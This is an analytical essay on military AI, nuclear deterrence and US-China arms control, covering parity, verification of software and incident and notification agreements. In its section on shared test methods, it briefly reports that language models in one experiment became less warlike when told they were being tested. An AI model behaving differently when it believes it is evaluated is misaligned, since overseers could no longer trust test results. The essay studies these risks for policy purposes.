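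The United States and China are closer to parity in AI models than in nuclear arsenals. Chinese leaders have more reason than American leaders to worry about a disarming attack, and SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's build-up. A larger arsenal could restore China's confidence without any dangerous use of AI, and Horowitz notes that bigger arsenals might reduce the need for such uses. But it would also make the arms race more expensive, and American planners might respond by seeking more weapons or better ways to track China's forces.

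Horowitz says his hypothesis still needs testing, and nobody outside these governments can measure their confidence directly. North Korea's confidence is hard to judge because it has a small arsenal but may trust its mobile launchers once they are in the field. It could be nervous at the start of a crisis and much less so a day later.

A 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists disputes the focus on second-strike forces. It argues that any technology that shifts the broader balance of power can be dangerous, even if every arsenal remains safe, and that the United States should keep its lead in innovation. On that view, software that left the balance unchanged would be harmless, but China's progress towards parity would itself be dangerous.

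### Safe arsenals and smaller wars

Secure nuclear forces may also have a drawback. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that when neither side can win a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a conventional one because it expects the other not to escalate. This idea became known as the stability-instability paradox. A common example is the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India fought back but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. Scholars disagree about how well the case fits, since Pakistan may have counted on fear of nuclear war to restrain India, which is nearly the reverse of Snyder's argument.

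The paradox suggests that there might be more conventional fighting if Horowitz is right and launchers and submarines stay hard to find. Two governments with equally good targeting software could then feel safe enough to use it against each other's ships and aircraft. If Lieber and Press are right and arsenals become vulnerable, the same governments might avoid even small clashes, but any clash that did occur would be more likely to turn nuclear.

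The paradox requires both sides to believe that a conventional war will stay conventional. That belief is weaker when the same headquarters, satellites and missiles serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts think. A state that is losing badly may see limited nuclear use as its best chance of forcing a halt. The paradox therefore seems a better guide to small confrontations, such as harassment by drones or a clash between patrol ships, than to a major war over Taiwan. Washington and Beijing might both take risks in a patrol-ship clash because they were confident that their arsenals were safe, but lose that confidence once strikes on missile bases and command posts began.

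## Agreements between rivals with similar AI

Rivals could reduce some of these dangers by agreement. The United States and China, for instance, could promise not to strike each other's missile-warning radars, or promise to call if faulty software sends a fleet the wrong way. Enemies have made similar promises before, sometimes during arms races. It is less clear whether two rivals with similar AI would reach such agreements more easily than two rivals where one has better AI.

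### Whether equals find restraint easier

An agreement to freeze military AI at current levels suits rivals better when their capabilities are similar. If one side is ahead, a freeze would keep the other in second place, and the leader would reject any deal that let its rival catch up. But parity also makes a little cheating more valuable. Secretly gaining three months would put a government ahead of an equal rival, but not ahead of one with a two-year lead.

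The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the hopeful view. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the United States tried to lock in its nuclear advantage in the 1940s and 1950s. The main treaties with the Soviet Union came after that advantage had largely disappeared and new weapons had made both sides less secure. An earlier attempt failed in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It offered to give them up once international inspection was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first.

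Unequal powers have reached agreements too. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when they banned most nuclear tests in 1963. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. It held for more than a decade, until Japan demanded equality and left.

The closest parallel to a lead in software may be the American lead in missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. When the two superpowers limited missile launchers in 1972, only the United States had deployed such missiles. It was reluctant to give up that lead, and the Soviet Union would not accept a ban on flight tests that would have preserved it, so the agreement did not limit multiple warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own the following year, and both countries went on to deploy thousands.

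China now makes the follower's argument about nuclear weapons. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China wants deep cuts in the American and Russian arsenals before it accepts any limits, because its own arsenal is much smaller.

Two American analysts suggest that near-parity in AI could make talks harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation. Both were speaking about willingness to talk, which requires little of a leader. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for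 the foreseeable future".

The two governments would also have to agree on what to limit. The gap between them is smaller in the ability of their models than in military use, so a freeze on military use would leave the PLA behind, while a cap on model ability would take away any lead the Pentagon has in models. Each government would probably propose the limit that favors it.

### What exists

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the summits of autumn 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding covers the decision to launch but not the warnings and advice that a leader sees beforehand. An official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 had achieved less. According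 to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the dialogue was about military AI, but Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. The dialogue did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative, treats decision support as a military use of AI. It asks states to test their systems, train users to resist automation bias, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Horowitz counts sixty endorsements, but China and Russia have not endorsed it. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties.

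The international REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) conferences have produced similar voluntary texts, with shrinking support from the great powers. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

In December 2025, the United States and Russia both opposed two UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI. The first, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The second, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI, passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that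 the United States had voted for a similar general resolution in 2024. In its statement on the 2025 vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

The general resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, where participants discussed decision-support systems and heard about Maven's use in Iran. The United States did not attend and Russia opposed any binding measures, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. A UN committee has since approved a Russian AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, but it explicitly excludes military uses, as the state-owned outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

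In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about "AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Analysts gave VOA mostly civilian examples, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites or accidentally shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a threshold for telling each other. Two days before the leaders met again in November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

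At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents may have gone further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "humans should always be involved" when a military decision relies on AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The words it quotes do not mention military decisions.

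| Text | United States | China | Russia | Conventional decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Yes, voluntary |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Yes, in general terms |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Yes, in general terms |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Yes, in general terms |
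| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Yes, but mainly calls for discussion |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not among the nine opponents | Against | No |
| Incident channel and dialogue, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Unclear |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not confirmed in those terms | Not a party | Yes, if Bessent's account is right |

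Even if Beijing confirmed the last promise, both armies could keep it without changing how they use decision-support software, because such software by definition leaves the decision to a person. An officer who approves one of Maven's recommendations every few seconds is still "involved". A rule on how long the officer must take, or what evidence the officer must see, would be stricter, but neither government has announced one.

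Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed a way for the three to communicate in a crisis. Putin said afterwards that nobody would force the countries to comply with the declaration.

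### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control treaties have usually relied on things inspectors can measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because the missiles carried different sets of warheads. Experts from both countries could check the reading. No such instrument exists for AI targeting models. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

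Software is also easy to copy and hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it a year later to check whether that copy had changed. But they could not rule out that the staff kept another copy elsewhere or installed a different version after the inspection.

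A rule requiring people to review targets is also hard to check. A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer considered the target for an hour or for three seconds. Logs could show the difference, but inspectors would have to rely on logs kept by the army they are inspecting.

If more thorough inspection let a rival run an army's targeting model, the rival could find out which disguises fool it, so the army would be foolish to agree. Data centres are easier to find and count than models, and limits on data centres might slow the training of very large models. But a finished planning tool needs much less hardware, and a data centre that serves the military may also serve banks and hospitals.

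How quickly a government must detect cheating depends on how much its rival gains by cheating. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose these are yearly payoffs and each government values each year's payoff at 90 percent of the previous year's. Compared with both holding back, a government that races secretly gains 1 a year until its rival finds out, then loses 1 a year because both race. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than about 6.6 years, because the discounted gains and losses are equal when 0.9^t = 0.5. If racing alone were worth 10, the yearly gain would be 7 and cheating would be worthwhile if it stayed secret for more than about 1.3 years.

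Rivals who can copy each other's AI within months have less to gain from a secret breakthrough, because it will not stay exclusive for long. But when rivals are evenly matched, even a brief advantage could decide a battle, and inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden model within months. Agreements therefore have a better chance if they cover actions that the other side can see for itself.

### An incidents agreement

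In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other, forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and set up regular meetings between the navies to go over complaints. It did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because the crew of the other ship could see a violation.

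Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. For decision support, it could require a government to disclose when a software error has caused its forces to move, and forbid staged attacks meant to test the rival's warning system. These terms would address accidental escalation and cases where one side moves its forces by mistake and the other side's system correctly warns of the movement. When both sides have AI, each may need the other's patience after such an error, but if only one side has it, only that side has such errors to explain, and its rival may see the agreement as a licence for carelessness.

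A state could cheat by calling a deliberate probe a software fault. Suppose 20 percent of incidents are deliberate. If the government responsible always says "accident", its rival learns nothing and still puts the chance of a deliberate act at 20 percent. Suppose the agreement also asks that government to pull its forces back, and it does so after 90 percent of real accidents but only 20 percent of deliberate probes, because withdrawing defeats their purpose. After a withdrawal, the chance that the incident was deliberate is

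(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = about 5 percent.

Without one, it rises to about 67 percent. An explanation is much more convincing if it comes with an act that a cheat would rather avoid.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has an encouraging record. *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Sean Lynn-Jones, 1985) reports that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain part of the fall, though the navies kept meeting after relations soured again. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over the right to sail there.

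China's record is less encouraging. Beijing suspended talks on maritime safety with the American military in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline is of little use if one government refuses to answer it to show displeasure.

### Notification

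Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to tell each other at least 24 hours before they test a long-range ballistic missile. China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009. Governments could extend the practice to large exercises and satellite launches that warning software might mistake for an attack. They could also announce when a new AI system begins to support warning or targeting, but a rival would find such an announcement much harder to check.

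Rivals can reduce false alarms by notifying each other before exercises and launches. This is more useful when both sides run warning software, because each side's exercises can then set off the other's system. But notification works only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was no threat.

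The obvious way to cheat is to announce an exercise and then attack. Russia said its troops in Belarus were there for exercises due to end on 20 February 2022, and four days later it invaded Ukraine from there. American intelligence had not believed the explanation. A warning system that automatically lowered its estimate of danger after every notice of an exercise would make this kind of cheating easier. Staffs would do better to treat a notice as one piece of evidence and keep watching for things an exercise doesn't need, such as large stocks of blood.

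### Shared test methods

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. CSET recommends that the United States do something similar for military decision support by explaining its safeguards and working with other countries on technical ways to prevent catastrophic failures. Two armies could, for example, publish how they measure false alarms, or how they check that a model reports uncertainty when its sensors fail. They would not have to share the models or the test data.

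A shared testing method would address the danger that both sides field unreliable software because each is afraid to spend time on testing. It would not remove that fear, but it would reduce the effort testing takes and give officers in both countries a standard to demand.

A state could test one version of its AI and field another, or publish a careful procedure and skip it in a crisis. Tests can mislead even when a state runs them in good faith, since the language models in Chupilkin's experiment became less warlike when told they were being tested. Sharing better testing methods may also help the rival find launchers more reliably. The safest methods to share are those that improve warning or control without improving attack.

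A partial precedent dates from December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about American coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union did develop such controls, but it had its own reasons to keep its officers from launching without permission. No comparable exchange has yet improved a military AI system, so the case for this measure rests mostly on the argument that each side is safer if the other's warnings are accurate.

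### Limits on attacking nuclear warning and command systems

The most valuable promise Washington and Beijing could make might be not to jam, hack or bomb the satellites, radars and communications that serve mainly to warn of nuclear attack or control nuclear weapons. In the earlier strike-or-wait game, a government that lost its warning sensors had more reason to fear an attack and more reason to strike first. Under such an agreement, planners on both sides could mark these systems as off limits in their targeting software. The agreement would reduce inadvertent escalation, and it would matter more when both militaries have targeting tools that might recommend such strikes on the same day.

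Parts of such an agreement have precedents from the Cold War. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A year later they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms limits. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after fighting in 1999 and 2025. But their agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, not command posts. None of these promises has been tested in a major war between nuclear powers.

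Open violations, such as bombing a radar, are easy to see without inspectors, but secret ones are harder to detect. A state could plant malicious software in a warning network and leave it there for years. Its rival might then find it in the middle of a crisis, which would create the risk of deliberate escalation that CSET describes. A state could also cheat by placing an ordinary headquarters beside a protected one, or by claiming that an ordinary headquarters controls nuclear weapons.

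In an agreement not to attack nuclear command and warning sites, the hardest sites to include are those that also serve conventional forces. The United States would be reluctant to spare a Chinese headquarters that was directing missiles at its aircraft carriers, even if it also controlled nuclear missiles. China would be reluctant to list its secret command posts, since the list would help an attacker. An agreement could start with large early-warning radars and satellites, whose positions both governments already know. That would leave the shared headquarters exposed, but it would protect the sensors that could show a frightened government that no missiles were coming.
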